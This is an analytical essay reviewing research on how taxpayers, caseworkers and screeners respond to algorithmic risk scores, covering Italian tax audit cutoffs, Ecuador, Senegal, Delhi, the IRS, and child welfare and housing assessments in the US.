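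The evidence that parents avoid services comes mostly from interviews, and it often concerns child protection agencies in general, not scores. Long before risk scores existed, parents feared that a nurse would report them or that a caseworker would come to the door. Interviews can show what parents fear and which services they avoid, but not how many families stay away or how many more do so because of a score.

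Figures on who uses a service don't establish whether people avoid it for fear of the record it would create either, since people have other reasons not to claim. Celhay and colleagues treat stigma as one of them. If a mother doesn't apply for food stamps, the files don't show whether she was ashamed or afraid of the record.

A county that counts food stamp use in its risk score could test whether this deters families from claiming. It would stop counting food stamps in some districts before others, in random order, and tell eligible families there that claiming could no longer raise their score. Researchers would need to draw their sample from something like birth records, because a list of existing clients would leave out families who stay away. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in claims from 57% to 60%, they would need about 4,200 families in each group, and more if families in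 the same district tend to behave alike. Families in the other districts should also get a letter that encourages them to claim but doesn't mention the score, since any reminder may prompt some people to apply. If claims rose equally in both groups, fear of the score had not been keeping families away.

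## Do audit scores make taxpayers honest or move the misreporting?

A small business can't avoid the tax authority as easily as a worried parent can avoid a clinic, so researchers have a tax return to study. But the owner supplies most of the information in it. If low sales attract an audit, the owner can declare more sales and pay the tax on them, or also claim more costs to offset them. Claiming more costs hardly changes the tax bill, even though the return looks less suspicious.

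### Italy tells businesses what it expects them to earn

In 1998 Italy introduced sector studies (*studi di settore*) for businesses and self-employed people with revenue of up to about €5.2 million. For each line of business, statisticians estimated how much revenue usually goes with a given amount of staff, floor space, equipment and other inputs. The tax authority used these estimates to calculate each business's presumed revenue from the inputs it reported. A business could face an audit under the system only if it declared less than its own presumed revenue.

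*Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) describes how the authority told businesses where the cutoff was through a free program called Gerico, released each year just before the tax season. Owners typed in the inputs, saw their presumed revenue and could still change the return before filing it.

In an invented example, the formula expects a restaurant to have revenue of €8,000 per table plus 1.5 times its wage bill. With 15 tables and €60,000 in wages, its presumed revenue is €210,000, but the owner had planned to declare €180,000. The owner could remove the risk of an audit by declaring another €30,000 of sales or by reporting 11 tables instead of 15, which lowers presumed revenue to €178,000. Understating wages would also lower presumed revenue, but wages are deductible, so the owner does better by understating tables, which doesn't raise taxable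 profit.

Economic theory also tends to recommend a cutoff for audits, but one that taxpayers can't move. Italian taxpayers could move theirs through the inputs they reported, and the tax authority did little to stop them. *Taxpayers' Choices under Studi di Settore* (Santoro, 2008) reports that the authority audited almost no reported inputs until 2004.

Santoro gives figures for the businesses that the system had covered from the start. Between 1998 and 2001, the share declaring less than their presumed revenue fell from 51% to 40%. Their average presumed revenue barely changed, going from €125,529 to €127,715, and an earlier analyst, Pisani, concluded that the business cycle could not explain this lack of growth. It is more likely that many owners were entering smaller inputs than that they were becoming more honest. Many tax advisers admitted having "played with Gerico". This evidence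 doesn't show how many businesses did it or how much tax they saved.

### A crowd at presumed revenue

Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer behaviour when audit rules are known*, studied about 23,000 manufacturing firms in the 2005 tax year and found that declared revenues bunched heavily at presumed revenue, as one would expect with a published cutoff. Firms with more employees declared more relative to their cutoffs, perhaps because sales are harder to hide from a large staff. Each industry's past audit rates and fines made no clear difference. Santoro and Fiorio call their results descriptive because they had no comparable firms outside the system.

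The spike is surprising because only about 4% of firms below the cutoff were audited. Santoro and Fiorio mention anecdotal evidence that tax consultants had spread the idea that an audit was automatic. If so, some of the system's effect came from a mistaken belief and might fade as people learned the true odds.

Di Gregorio and colleagues had far more data, with over 26 million files from 2007 to 2016. In the first four years, the number of files within one percentage point above presumed revenue was nearly ten times what they would expect without the cutoff. The extra revenue that these businesses declared was modest, at about 1% of average revenue when spread across all businesses.

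The businesses were probably changing their returns and not their sales, because Gerico came out months after the tax year had ended. Bunching was also more common in places with more tax evasion, and in trades that sell to the public, where no business customer reports the purchase. A return that declares exactly the presumed revenue is therefore weak evidence of honesty. A restaurant owner who declares €210,000 may have taken €210,000, or may have taken €260,000 and declared only the amount Gerico presumed.

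### Did the pressure raise any tax?

A reform that began in 2011 gives better evidence. Italy offered more protection from audits to businesses that reported at least their presumed revenue, if several of their accounting ratios also looked normal, and promised more scrutiny of the rest. Sectors entered this "reward regime" at different times, so Di Gregorio and colleagues could compare those already in it with those still waiting.

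Businesses that had declared too little to reach the cutoff declared more, and some that had declared more than they needed to declared less. The increases outweighed the reductions, so declared revenue rose by around 12% on average over six years, and declared profits by 16.2%.

Declared costs rose as well, by 2% in the first year and 20.7% in the last. The offset was larger than these percentages suggest. For a business that had declared revenue of €100,000 and costs of €80,000, the average increases would add €12,000 to revenue but only €3,240 to profit. Its declared costs must therefore have risen by €8,760, which keeps nearly three quarters of the new revenue out of the tax base.

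Three quarters of the improvement was not necessarily fake, because a bar that kept some of its sales off the books probably kept some of its drink purchases off them too, and may start declaring both together. Di Gregorio and colleagues had only the declared figures, so they couldn't separate real costs from invented ones. But profits rose, and they would have stayed the same if the owners had simply moved their misreporting from sales to costs.

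Di Gregorio and colleagues also argue that the original system, before the reform, did better than auditing everybody at the same rate without announcing a cutoff. They had no data on such a system, so they rely on a theorem. Under certain conditions, each extra percentage point of difference in audit risk between the two sides of the cutoff raises declared income by less than the one before. If widening the difference from four percentage points to eight raised declarations, then going from zero to four must have raised them by at least as much. But the argument treats each business's cutoff as fixed, and owners who reported fewer tables were changing theirs.

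Two smaller Italian studies are consistent with the evidence from the reward regime. *Do Small Businesses Respond to an Increase in the Probability of a Tax Audit?* follows 71,000 businesses through a 2006 reform that ended an audit exemption for businesses that kept stricter accounts. It finds that businesses in general reported larger inventories, but only those likely to notice a higher audit risk reported more turnover and profit.

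The other study concerns a letter that the authority sent in 2009 to taxpayers whom it suspected of overstating certain costs. Fiorio and Santoro (2024), in *Tax enforcement activities*, found that recipients then reported less of these costs and more of other costs, which the letter hadn't mentioned. The decrease was larger than the increase, so taxable income rose. In an earlier version, *Evidence-Based Threat-of-Audit Letters*, the effect on taxable income was much smaller than the effect on the targeted costs, so an authority that looked only at those costs would have greatly overestimated how much the letter raised taxable income.

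### A mark out of ten

From the 2018 tax year, Italy replaced the sector studies with reliability indices (ISA), which score each business from 1 to 10. A score of 8 or more brings rewards. Before filing, a business can still choose to declare further income, which the Italian revenue agency counts towards the score (Agenzia delle Entrate, 2026).

*Gli Indici Sintetici di Affidabilità Fiscale*, a statistical report from the finance ministry's Direzione Studi e Ricerche Economico-Fiscali, gives the latest official figures. In the 2024 tax year the indices covered 2.69 million taxpayers, and 46.7% of them scored at least 8. Those taxpayers declared an average income of €91,082, compared with €56,100 for all taxpayers covered, which implies an average of about €25,500 for those below 8.

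Businesses with better scores declared more than three times as much income as those with worse scores, but some of that difference is built in, because declaring more income is one way to get a better score. A struggling business can also score badly without hiding anything, so the difference doesn't reliably separate honest businesses from dishonest ones. The number of taxpayers scoring 8 or above rose by 2.2% from the year before, but the ministry had revised the indices in between, partly because of a new classification of industries. These counts and averages have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the indices changed anybody's behaviour.

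Sistema Ratio, an Italian trade newsletter, complains that tax offices increasingly treat a score below 8 on the indices, together with unusually low profits, as a starting point for claiming that a business has undeclared revenue. If that is right, businesses have a stronger reason to reach 8, honestly or not.

Self-employed Italians failed to pay 59.8% of the income tax they owed in 2022, down slightly from 60.9% in 2021, according to a document from the Council of the EU. Total tax evasion in Italy fell sharply in the years before 2023, according to Amati (2026), in *Aggiornamento delle stime sull'evasione fiscale*. Too much else changed in those years to credit the fall to the indices.

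### Ecuador's firms find some more costs

The clearest case of misreporting that moved comes from Ecuador, where the tax authority used a data match rather than a predictive risk score. It compared companies' returns with what third parties had reported about them, and told companies when their declared revenue looked too low.

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) reports that most firms did not respond to such a notice. Those that did respond declared more revenue, and when the notice gave the third-party figure, they matched it.

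Firms that declared more revenue also declared more costs. In the 2014 version of the paper, Carrillo and colleagues put the increase at 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. At that rate, a firm that declared another $10,000 of sales would also declare $9,600 more in costs, leaving $400 of extra taxable profit. With an illustrative tax rate of 25%, the authority would collect an extra $100, compared with $2,500 if declared costs had stayed the same.

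Carrillo and colleagues think the firms reported more sales, which the authority could check, and offset them by overstating costs, which it couldn't. That is a more natural reading than that all the costs were real. Some may have been, as with the bar's drinks, but if all of them were, these firms had been making a profit of only 4% on the sales they left out, which seems too little to justify the trouble of hiding them.

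This may explain why Italy did better. Its reward regime required normal accounting ratios as well as enough revenue, so an owner who invented too many costs risked losing the protection. Ecuador's notices covered only revenue. This is only a plausible guess, because the countries differ in so many other ways. Still, Carrillo and colleagues similarly argue in a policy brief that third-party reports alone are unlikely to help low-income countries collect much more tax. They expect such reports to become more useful as they cover more transactions and as authorities get better at checking everything else.

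### Inspectors who don't follow the list

The discussion so far has covered how taxpayers adapt. A score won't deter them for long unless inspectors act on it, and inspectors have their own views about whom to audit.

In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of one year's audits, and a risk score selected the other half using a transparent formula that researchers had built from newly digitised tax data. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues found in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than the ones inspectors had chosen, and that the algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion. Another version of the paper gives 18 points and 89%. The algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective, and they didn't reduce corruption.

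An earlier abstract was more favourable to the algorithm. In it, Brockmeyer described the two halves as detecting similar amounts of evasion, with the algorithm's audits taking less time and fewer staff. That abstract also reported the lower completion rate, which differences in the firms' recorded characteristics couldn't explain.

Inspectors both ignored the score and outperformed it, and it's hard to say how much of their better performance came from ignoring it. Audits that weren't carried out found nothing, which lowered the algorithm's results. If completed audits in both halves had found the same amount on average, the 17-point gap in completion could produce a 47% shortfall only if inspectors completed about 36% of their own cases. If they completed more than that, the algorithm's completed audits must also have found less. Inspectors may have known things about local firms that weren't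 in the data, or worked harder on cases they had picked themselves. A fairer test would mix the two lists, hide from inspectors how each firm was chosen, and require them to finish every audit.

Inspectors don't always outperform algorithms, even in Senegal. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) attribute officials' weaker performance on the country's property tax to limited knowledge, not collusion with owners. They consider algorithms a promising way to expand the tax base. One possible reason for the difference from company audits is that a formula can work well from a building's visible features, while an evading company leaves its most important features out of its return.

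Under Delhi's value added tax, a business can deduct the tax on its purchases, so a false invoice from a company that exists only on paper is worth money. Researchers trained a model on tax returns to find these bogus firms. According to *Who's bogus?* (2018), they had labels only for the firms that the tax department had caught.

In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) found no significant increase in cancelled registrations or recovered tax, even though the model did well by the usual standards, both on old data and in the field. They could tell because they had kept a random group of firms off the inspection list.

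An invented example shows why that group matters. Suppose inspectors visit 100 flagged firms and the department cancels 60 of them, a hit rate of 60%. Suppose that, through its ordinary work, the department also cancels 57 of 100 similar firms that the researchers kept off the list. The inspections have then added only three cancellations, so the hit rate is a very poor measure of their value.

In Delhi, inspectors visited firms that the model chose, and its predictions held up, but enforcement didn't measurably increase. Barwahwala and colleagues attribute this to selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing procedures. The study also provides little evidence about deterrence, because a bogus firm's owner who expected no consequence from an inspection would have had no reason to become honest or to cheat in a new way.

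### America's secret score and its random audits

For decades, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has ranked returns with a secret audit selection score called the Discriminant Function, or DIF, and it does not tell taxpayers how to reach a safe score. Santoro and Fiorio note that many tax professionals claim to have worked out the DIF's main features.

The IRS also audits some returns at random under its National Research Program. In 2019 TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, reported that in most classes of return the highest DIF scores hadn't led to larger tax assessments than lower ones. The IRS replied that its random audits supported the scoring formula.

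Both could be right. An examiner may audit a low-scoring return because something else about it looked wrong, so audited low-scoring returns are probably worse than low-scoring returns in general. Comparing only audited returns would then make the score look weaker than it is. But TIGTA had other reasons to doubt the score. It later looked at 1,142 returns with combined losses of at least $100,000. Audits of these returns produced an average assessment of $53,183. TIGTA pointed out that such returns had proved more productive to audit than those DIF selected, yet the small-business division still used DIF to choose most of its audits.

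Public information on how the IRS selects audits in 2026 comes largely from lawyers' guides, which are weak evidence. Mondaq calls DIF a legacy system that has long been the main way of selecting audits, and also describes newer AI tools. *Why does the IRS audit tax returns?*, a law firm's guide, lists DIF, a companion score for unreported income, automatic matching of returns with forms from employers and banks, and the random audits.

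### Auditing the lines that nobody mentioned

Italy's results favour the view that pressure produces some real compliance, and Ecuador's favour the view that it mostly moves the misreporting. Neither set of results can settle the matter, because an honest correction and a dishonest one can look identical on a tax return. Here are two invented bars that respond to a notice in exactly the same way:

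| | Honest bar | Dishonest bar |
|---|---|---|
| Declared revenue, before and after | €100,000, then €110,000 | €100,000, then €110,000 |
| Declared costs, before and after | €80,000, then €88,000 | €80,000, then €88,000 |
| True revenue | €110,000 | €110,000 |
| True costs | €88,000 | €80,000 |
| Profit still hidden | €0 | €8,000 |

Before the notice, the first bar was hiding €2,000 of profit and the second was hiding €10,000. Each now declares €2,000 more. The first therefore reports its full profit, but the second still hides €8,000 and has moved most of its misreporting to a different line.

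A tax authority could tell such businesses apart by combining randomised notices with full audits. It would send one group a notice about their expected revenue, a second group the same notice with a warning that it will check costs too, and a third group nothing. After everybody has filed, it would draw businesses at random from each group and audit every line of their returns, including any inputs to the score. The auditors shouldn't know who got which notice, and they would have to finish all their assigned audits, or the experiment would run into Senegal's problem.

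The comparison should use the profit businesses still hide rather than the profit they declare. The notice has made people more honest if hidden profit falls by as much as declared profit rises. If declared revenue jumps but hidden profit stays the same, the misreporting has moved. The second notice would show whether a warning about costs is enough to stop that.

Testing this with audits would be expensive. If hidden profit typically varies between businesses by about €20,000 (one standard deviation), the authority would need nearly 1,600 full audits in each group to have a good chance of detecting an average fall of €2,000. Even then, it would learn only about misreporting that a thorough audit can find, and auditors can miss cash sales that left no trace. It should also repeat the audits a year or two later, since Italian owners had several tax seasons to get used to Gerico.

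## Do caseworkers change inputs to get the score they want?

Caseworkers usually fill in the assessments of the people they serve, so a caseworker who has already decided what should happen can choose answers that support that decision, much as officials in Colombia altered families' poverty scores. The fullest account of this in child welfare comes from a foster care agency in Wisconsin, where staff use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS).

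### One form for treatment, placement and pay

CANS has 104 items in eight areas, according to Saxena and Guha's *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Its designers intended it to help the people around a child discuss the child's needs and plan care, not to predict anything. Wisconsin now also uses the answers to recommend mental health services and one of five levels of foster care, and to calculate what the state pays the foster parents. A caseworker completes the form within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and repeats it every six months.

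Each repeat assessment can cut the foster parents' pay. Suppose the state pays a supplement of $30 a month for each point on the items that affect pay, not counting items rated 1. An older child who starts with five of these items rated 2 and two rated 3 has 16 points, so the supplement is $480 a month. After six months of therapy and patient care, three of the 2s have become 1s. The total falls to 10 points and the supplement to $300. One supervisor complained that some devoted foster parents were getting half as much as others who put in no effort.

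The state advises workers to count needs that an intervention is masking, which could prevent some of these cuts. A worker who followed this advice might leave some of those three items at 2, and a colleague who hadn't read it might call that gaming.

### Keeping a carer, or filling the only bed

In their 2021 study of the agency, Saxena and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 staff they interviewed quickly recognised CANS as the "rate-setting tool". The worker enters the ratings and the software calculates a payment. If the foster parents think it is too low, the worker changes the ratings to raise it.

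Staff mostly explained raising ratings as a way to keep carers. Good foster homes are scarce, and children who move repeatedly do badly, so a worker who refuses to raise a rating may have to move the child again. Staff also thought the basic rate was too low. But they said some foster parents ran their homes like a business and exaggerated children's behaviour. One supervisor said a carer who had received $1,500 for the last child would demand the same for the next.

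Staff sometimes changed ratings because the form left out something about the child. The ratings cover behaviour over the past 30 days. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. Staff knew this was coming and edited the ratings in advance.

They also changed ratings when the software recommended a residential centre with no free beds. This let them send the child to the only place available, a group home or foster home that might not be equipped for the child's needs. These changes presumably lowered the ratings, unlike the changes made for pay, which raised them. The same ratings also determine which services the software recommends, so changing them can lead it to recommend the wrong ones. Saxena and Guha report that some children were going to services they didn't need.

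Half of the people interviewed said that new caseworkers learned how to game the form from colleagues and from experience. Inflated ratings can also start with foster parents, whose pay depends on the answers. Caseworkers are supposed to talk to teachers and others who know the child, but one consultant said that heavy caseloads left time only for the foster parents, so a worker may record an exaggeration in good faith.

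None of this shows how often staff alter ratings. Saxena and Guha draw on 20 interviews and on 80 meetings observed by one researcher. The 2021 paper also had 20 interviews, and wherever both papers give a participant's job and years of experience, those details match. The two papers therefore probably analyse the same interviews, in which case the second does not independently confirm the first. Only two of the 20 people interviewed were case managers, who deal directly with families, while eight were supervisors. The percentages in both papers are shares of people who raised a point, not shares of assessments, and nobody compared the ratings with an independent assessment of the children.

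### Going back to fix the risk assessment

More than 30 American states have used a set of forms called Structured Decision Making. Its risk assessment sorts families into risk levels using a checklist of things like earlier reports about the family and a parent's drug use. *Standardizing Discretion in Child Protective Service Work* (Bosk, 2015) draws on interviews with 66 child protection workers in Michigan and Connecticut. In one state, the score determined what happened in every confirmed case, including whether the person responsible went on a central register of abuse and neglect. In the other, workers had to complete the form but could decide how to use the result.

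In *All Unhappy Families* (2015), Bosk describes how workers in the stricter state dealt with scores they disagreed with. One man said he decided on the risk level himself and the form's result nearly always matched. When it didn't, he said, "I've got to go back and fix it." Another said the form's result differed from his own view in 60% of his cases. A third worker disagreed with the score about once every two months and let it stand.

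Caseworkers could change a score without inventing facts. One question is whether the main carer currently has a substance abuse problem. If a parent has voluntarily gone into treatment and is doing very well, some workers answer yes and others no. One worker described a mother whose former husband had beaten her. The worker thought she could answer the domestic violence question either way, depending on whether she counted past relationships.

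Most of the workers didn't feel free to change inputs to get the score they wanted. Of the 35 Bosk interviewed in the stricter state, 24 felt bound by the score. One went through the form three times looking for a legitimate way to lower a score she thought was too high, but refused to "fudge it". Eleven of the 24 resented the restriction, while 13 were relieved not to carry the whole responsibility. *The Goldilocks Problem* (Bosk, 2017), a later summary, reports that about a third of the workers in that state ignored the policy entirely. That is a share of the workers interviewed, so it doesn't measure what share of scores they changed.

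The workers who reported manipulating the form were white men or had more than ten years' experience. Black and female workers reported spending hours making sure that the scores matched the evidence. Two families in identical circumstances could therefore get different scores depending on which worker assessed them, although the form was meant to prevent this.

Workers who didn't change the answers had other ways to influence a case. The score mattered only after they had confirmed an allegation, and they had 30 days to investigate. Some used that time to help a family fix the problem so that they wouldn't have to confirm the allegation. Others separated the child from the family under an informal agreement. So even if workers answer every question honestly, they have already chosen which cases get scored.

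In the other state, most workers said the form had little or no effect on their decisions, so they had little reason to alter it. The contrast suggests that workers change answers when a score has consequences they can't otherwise avoid, though the states may differ in other ways that matter. The stricter state had no formal procedure for lowering a score. In *What Counts?* (2016), Bosk recommends letting workers ask a committee of experts to raise or lower one.

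UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, which summarises Bosk and Feely's *The goldilocks problem* (2020), reports that some workers in the stricter state raised scores and others lowered them to get the outcome they thought was right. Bosk also cites research by Lyle and Graham, who found that workers in Illinois inflated risk scores to get services for their clients.

### When the notes and the score disagree

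If workers choose a score first, their written notes might reveal it. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) tested how well notes and scores agreed in Washington State. An earlier project had converted the risks described in the notes from 2,000 cases into numbers. Saxena and colleagues compared these numbers with workers' ratings on a form called the Washington Assessment of Risk Model.

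| Item | Form shows no risk, among cases where the notes describe one | Form shows moderate or higher risk, among cases where the notes describe none |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's poor emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child unable to protect itself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

On most items, workers were more likely to leave out a risk their notes described than to record one their notes ruled out. The last item is an exception, perhaps because a baby can't protect itself even in a safe home.

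The workers had a possible motive for scoring low, because a low overall rating let them investigate without seeing the child. But Saxena and colleagues warn against treating a mismatch between the form and the notes as an error, and a mismatch is even weaker evidence of manipulation. The worker may have written the notes weeks later, or the danger may have passed in the meantime. For example, a worker might rate a sexual abuse case as high risk on the form, then write in the notes that there is no continuing danger because the mother now keeps the abuser away.

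The parent's cooperation with the agency predicted overall risk more strongly than any other item in the study. Each extra point on that item multiplied the odds of a risk finding by about 1.5. The cooperation score depends on the worker's own impression of the parent, so a worker who wanted a different overall rating could perhaps justify one without changing the factual items.

A follow-up by Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested whether two other assessments predicted which children would go home to their parents. Parents complete one, about their attitudes to parenting, and caseworkers complete the other, about how the family is functioning. The most accurate model using only these scores was right 86.4% of the time, but it identified only 16.7% of the cases in which children did not go home. These percentages imply that the test covered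 44 families, that six of them were not reunited, and that the model identified one of those six. Predicting that every child would go home would therefore have been right just as often.

Moon and colleagues suggest that the scores may reflect how parents responded to the caseworkers' help, or what the people filling in the forms wanted. Most parents wanted their children back, and the caseworkers' team existed to reunite families. If everyone tends to give good ratings, the ratings no longer distinguish between families. But if workers had adjusted each family's ratings to match their planned recommendation to the court, the ratings should have predicted the result well. The test is too small to rule out such adjustments. It also doesn't show whether the scores measure danger, because a court's decision to send a child home doesn't prove that the child will be safe there.

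### Several chances at a housing score

Many American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people get scarce housing first. It asks about health, drug use and other signs of vulnerability, and people with higher scores get higher priority. Brown, Fyall and colleagues (2021), in *A Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System*, studied its use in King County, which includes Seattle. In 2019 they spoke to 18 people who had recently got housing, 27 front-line staff and 11 policy leaders.

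One policy leader said that the only people who hadn't worked out how to game the questionnaire were those who should have had priority. That is an opinion, and the study doesn't measure gaming, but it does describe weak controls. Some staff gave the questionnaire without any training, and nobody checked how they did it. People who used several agencies answered it several times.

Repeated interviews can raise scores even if everyone is honest. Suppose a person is equally likely to score 7, 8 or 9 on any given day, and only a 9 leads to housing. With one interview, the chance of getting housing is one in three. If three agencies each interview the person and the county uses the highest score, the chance is 19 in 27, or about 70%. Someone whose caseworker arranges more interviews is therefore more likely to get housing than an equally vulnerable person who has fewer.

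Other pressures pushed scores down. Some people didn't want to tell a stranger about a sexual assault, and others had to answer questions about drug use while staying in a shelter that required sobriety. The county's data showed that Black people scored lower than white people, and some of those interviewed thought that Black clients were less willing to confide in white staff. Helping a frightened client to answer fully makes the score more accurate, but an outside observer could easily mistake it for telling a client which answers earn points, which may make the score less accurate.

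Staff also lost motivation to give the questionnaire to people they expected to score too low, and one assessor spoke of using it "less and less". If staff skipped many of those people, the county would get a distorted picture of who was homeless. King County stopped using the scores to set priorities in October 2020 and had dropped the questionnaire by March 2022. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) reports that the company behind the questionnaire announced in 2020 that it would phase it out, and notes that answers may vary with the interviewer. San Diego was still using it in January 2025 as part of a larger assessment. The Regional Task Force on Homelessness's *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025) let outreach workers there give it at any meeting once they had gained the person's trust. Waiting should lead to more truthful answers, but it also lets the worker choose when to ask.

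### A repaired decision can leave a worse record

Saxena and Guha call what the Wisconsin staff do "gamification", because newcomers learn from colleagues how to play with the data. But the researchers prefer the term "repair work", because staff put in extra effort to make a bad rule work for their clients.

The carer with a standard price fits the first description, and the child with holiday depression fits the second. Many cases probably fit both. A worker who exaggerates a child's problems to keep a good foster home may well be helping the child, but the state then pays for needs the child doesn't have. Repair is a more natural explanation for the altered risk assessments, because altering them gained no one any money. But the evidence for repair is almost entirely about motives. The man who disagreed with 60% of his scores might have been an excellent judge of risk or a very overconfident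 one, and no one checked what happened to the families.

Whatever the motive, the altered ratings stay on file, and an agency may later use them to train a model. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 foster children have serious behavioural problems. Placements break down for 60 of these children and for 80 of the other 800. Workers then give a high rating to 200 of the 800 as well. If workers choose these children because their carers want more money, the children are at no more risk than the rest of the 800. If workers choose them because of dangers that the form leaves out, 50 of the 80 breakdowns happen among these 200.

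| Ratings | Breakdowns among children rated high | Breakdowns among the rest | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 0.63 |
| Raised for pay | 80 of 400 (20%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 0.60 |
| Raised because of hidden dangers | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 0.72 |

Ratings become less informative when workers raise them for pay, but more informative when workers raise them because of hidden dangers, since this adds the workers' own knowledge to the data. A model trained on those records would appear to perform well, and the agency might be tempted to rely on it more and on its workers less. But if the agency told staff to consider only what the form asks, the AUC would fall back to 0.63. The model would also predict breakdowns for 5% of the children with low ratings, when the true figure would now be 10%.

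The example assumes that extra pay doesn't affect breakdowns. If the pay leads some foster parents to carry on, fewer of the highly rated children will lose their homes. A later model will then underestimate how much those children depend on the money.

### Checking the entries against a second opinion

To find out whether its staff alter ratings, an agency could have a second assessor rate a random sample of children. This assessor would speak to the child, the foster parents and a teacher, without knowing the first worker's ratings, the foster parents' pay or which places were available. Comparing ratings with case notes, as in Washington, costs less, but the same worker writes both and can make them agree to get a particular result.

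Two honest assessors will often disagree, so the pattern of differences is more useful than any single difference, which doesn't prove that a worker manipulated a rating. On CANS, only certain items affect pay, and a rating of 1 on those items doesn't increase it. If workers are raising ratings for money, they should often give a 2 where the second assessor gives a 1, and much more so on the items that affect pay than on the others. If they are adjusting ratings to match the available places, their ratings should drop below the second assessor's when residential centres are full.

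To tell whether workers were correcting the score or distorting it, the agency would also have to follow the children. It would compare children whose worker had rated them higher than the second assessor did with children who got the same ratings from the second assessor but no increase from their worker. If the first group later needed much more emergency psychiatric care, the workers probably knew something the form had missed. If the two groups did equally well, the increases probably had more to do with money. Placement breakdowns would be a poor outcome to use, because the extra pay might prevent them.

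The agency could test the effect of money directly by fixing foster parents' pay for a year for a randomly chosen half of the children, while assessing all of them as usual. If ratings on the items that normally affect pay fell faster in that half, money had been keeping them high. The agency should promise not to punish anyone for what the audit finds, since workers who feared for their jobs could start adjusting their case notes too.

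## Do child protection workers improve on the score when they depart from it?

Wisconsin's caseworkers fill in the assessment themselves, so they can change the result by changing their answers. A hotline screener has less control over the score when a tool computes it mainly from old records. A screener who disagrees with such a score usually has to depart from it openly, so researchers can compare the decision with the score and sometimes with what happened to the child.

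### Allegheny County's defaults and overrides

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016, combined two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Each model gave every child on the report a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool displayed a "mandatory screen-in", which only a supervisor could override.

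Supervisors often overrode the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the county investigated only 66% of the cases the tool displayed as mandatory. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covered a slightly longer period and found a lower override rate, at 21% of children.

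The county still uses the tool, but it no longer predicts further reports. The second version, introduced in November 2018, stopped using data on public assistance, started using birth records and added a default to screen out low-scoring referrals. Most of the research is about the first version, so it is better evidence of how screeners behave than of how the present tool performs.

That version did change which cases the county investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correctly calculated score made them mandatory.

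### When the tool displayed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, a software fault replaced some of the tool's input data, including parts of families' child welfare histories, with zeros. Most scores were still right or close to right, but some were far too low and a few were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study whether screeners followed wrong scores.

Screeners followed incorrect scores less than correct ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent nearly 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigators who visited these families then opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the rest.

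The screeners could have responded as they did without spotting the errors. Suppose a screener reads a family's file, rates it on the same 1 to 20 scale, and averages that rating with the displayed score. Two families both have a displayed score of 13, but the screener rates one 13 and the other 19 from their full records. The averages are 13 and 16, so the screener is more worried about the second family without suspecting that its displayed score is wrong.

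The fault does show that screeners kept reading the files. The correct history was on another screen, and these screeners had learned to use it before the tool existed. Reading the files protects families against software errors. But the fault is much weaker evidence that screeners can tell when a correctly calculated score is wrong about a particular child, because then no other screen shows the right answer.

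Screeners also did less well with false alarms. They still sent 57% of the cases that the tool wrongly displayed as mandatory for investigation.

### Black and white families

Cheng and colleagues compared the county's decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. They left out reports where the law or an open case already determined whether the county would investigate.

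| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 |

The paper's headline result, that workers cut the racial gap from 20 points to 9, compares their decisions with what the tool would have produced alone. The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the 20-point gap never occurred. Compared with the workers' own record before the tool, the gap narrowed by only about two points. The score's gap also depends on the cutoff. Workers were less unequal than the score at every cutoff from 10 to 20, but a cutoff of 15 gives the second-largest gap in that range.

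Going easier on Black families only partly explains how workers narrowed the gap. They closed the reports of 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children against the hypothetical rule. The paper's totals imply that they also investigated 13.1% of Black children and 19.5% of white children whom the rule would have left alone. Three of the supervisors said they don't look at race at all, while some screeners said they make allowance for reporters who are quicker to report Black families.

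The table also suggests that the county investigated far more children after it got the tool, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change. The two teams selected their cases differently. Cheng's team later reran its whole analysis on an updated dataset from the county. Workers' decisions were still less unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been, but some of the smaller results changed, including the rise in investigations.

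Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan also studied Allegheny County after the tool arrived. According to *Better Together?*, their 2024 paper finds that racial disparities in the agency's interventions fell, but the results for children's welfare were less clear. Vaithianathan helped create the tool, so independent confirmation of the finding would be valuable.

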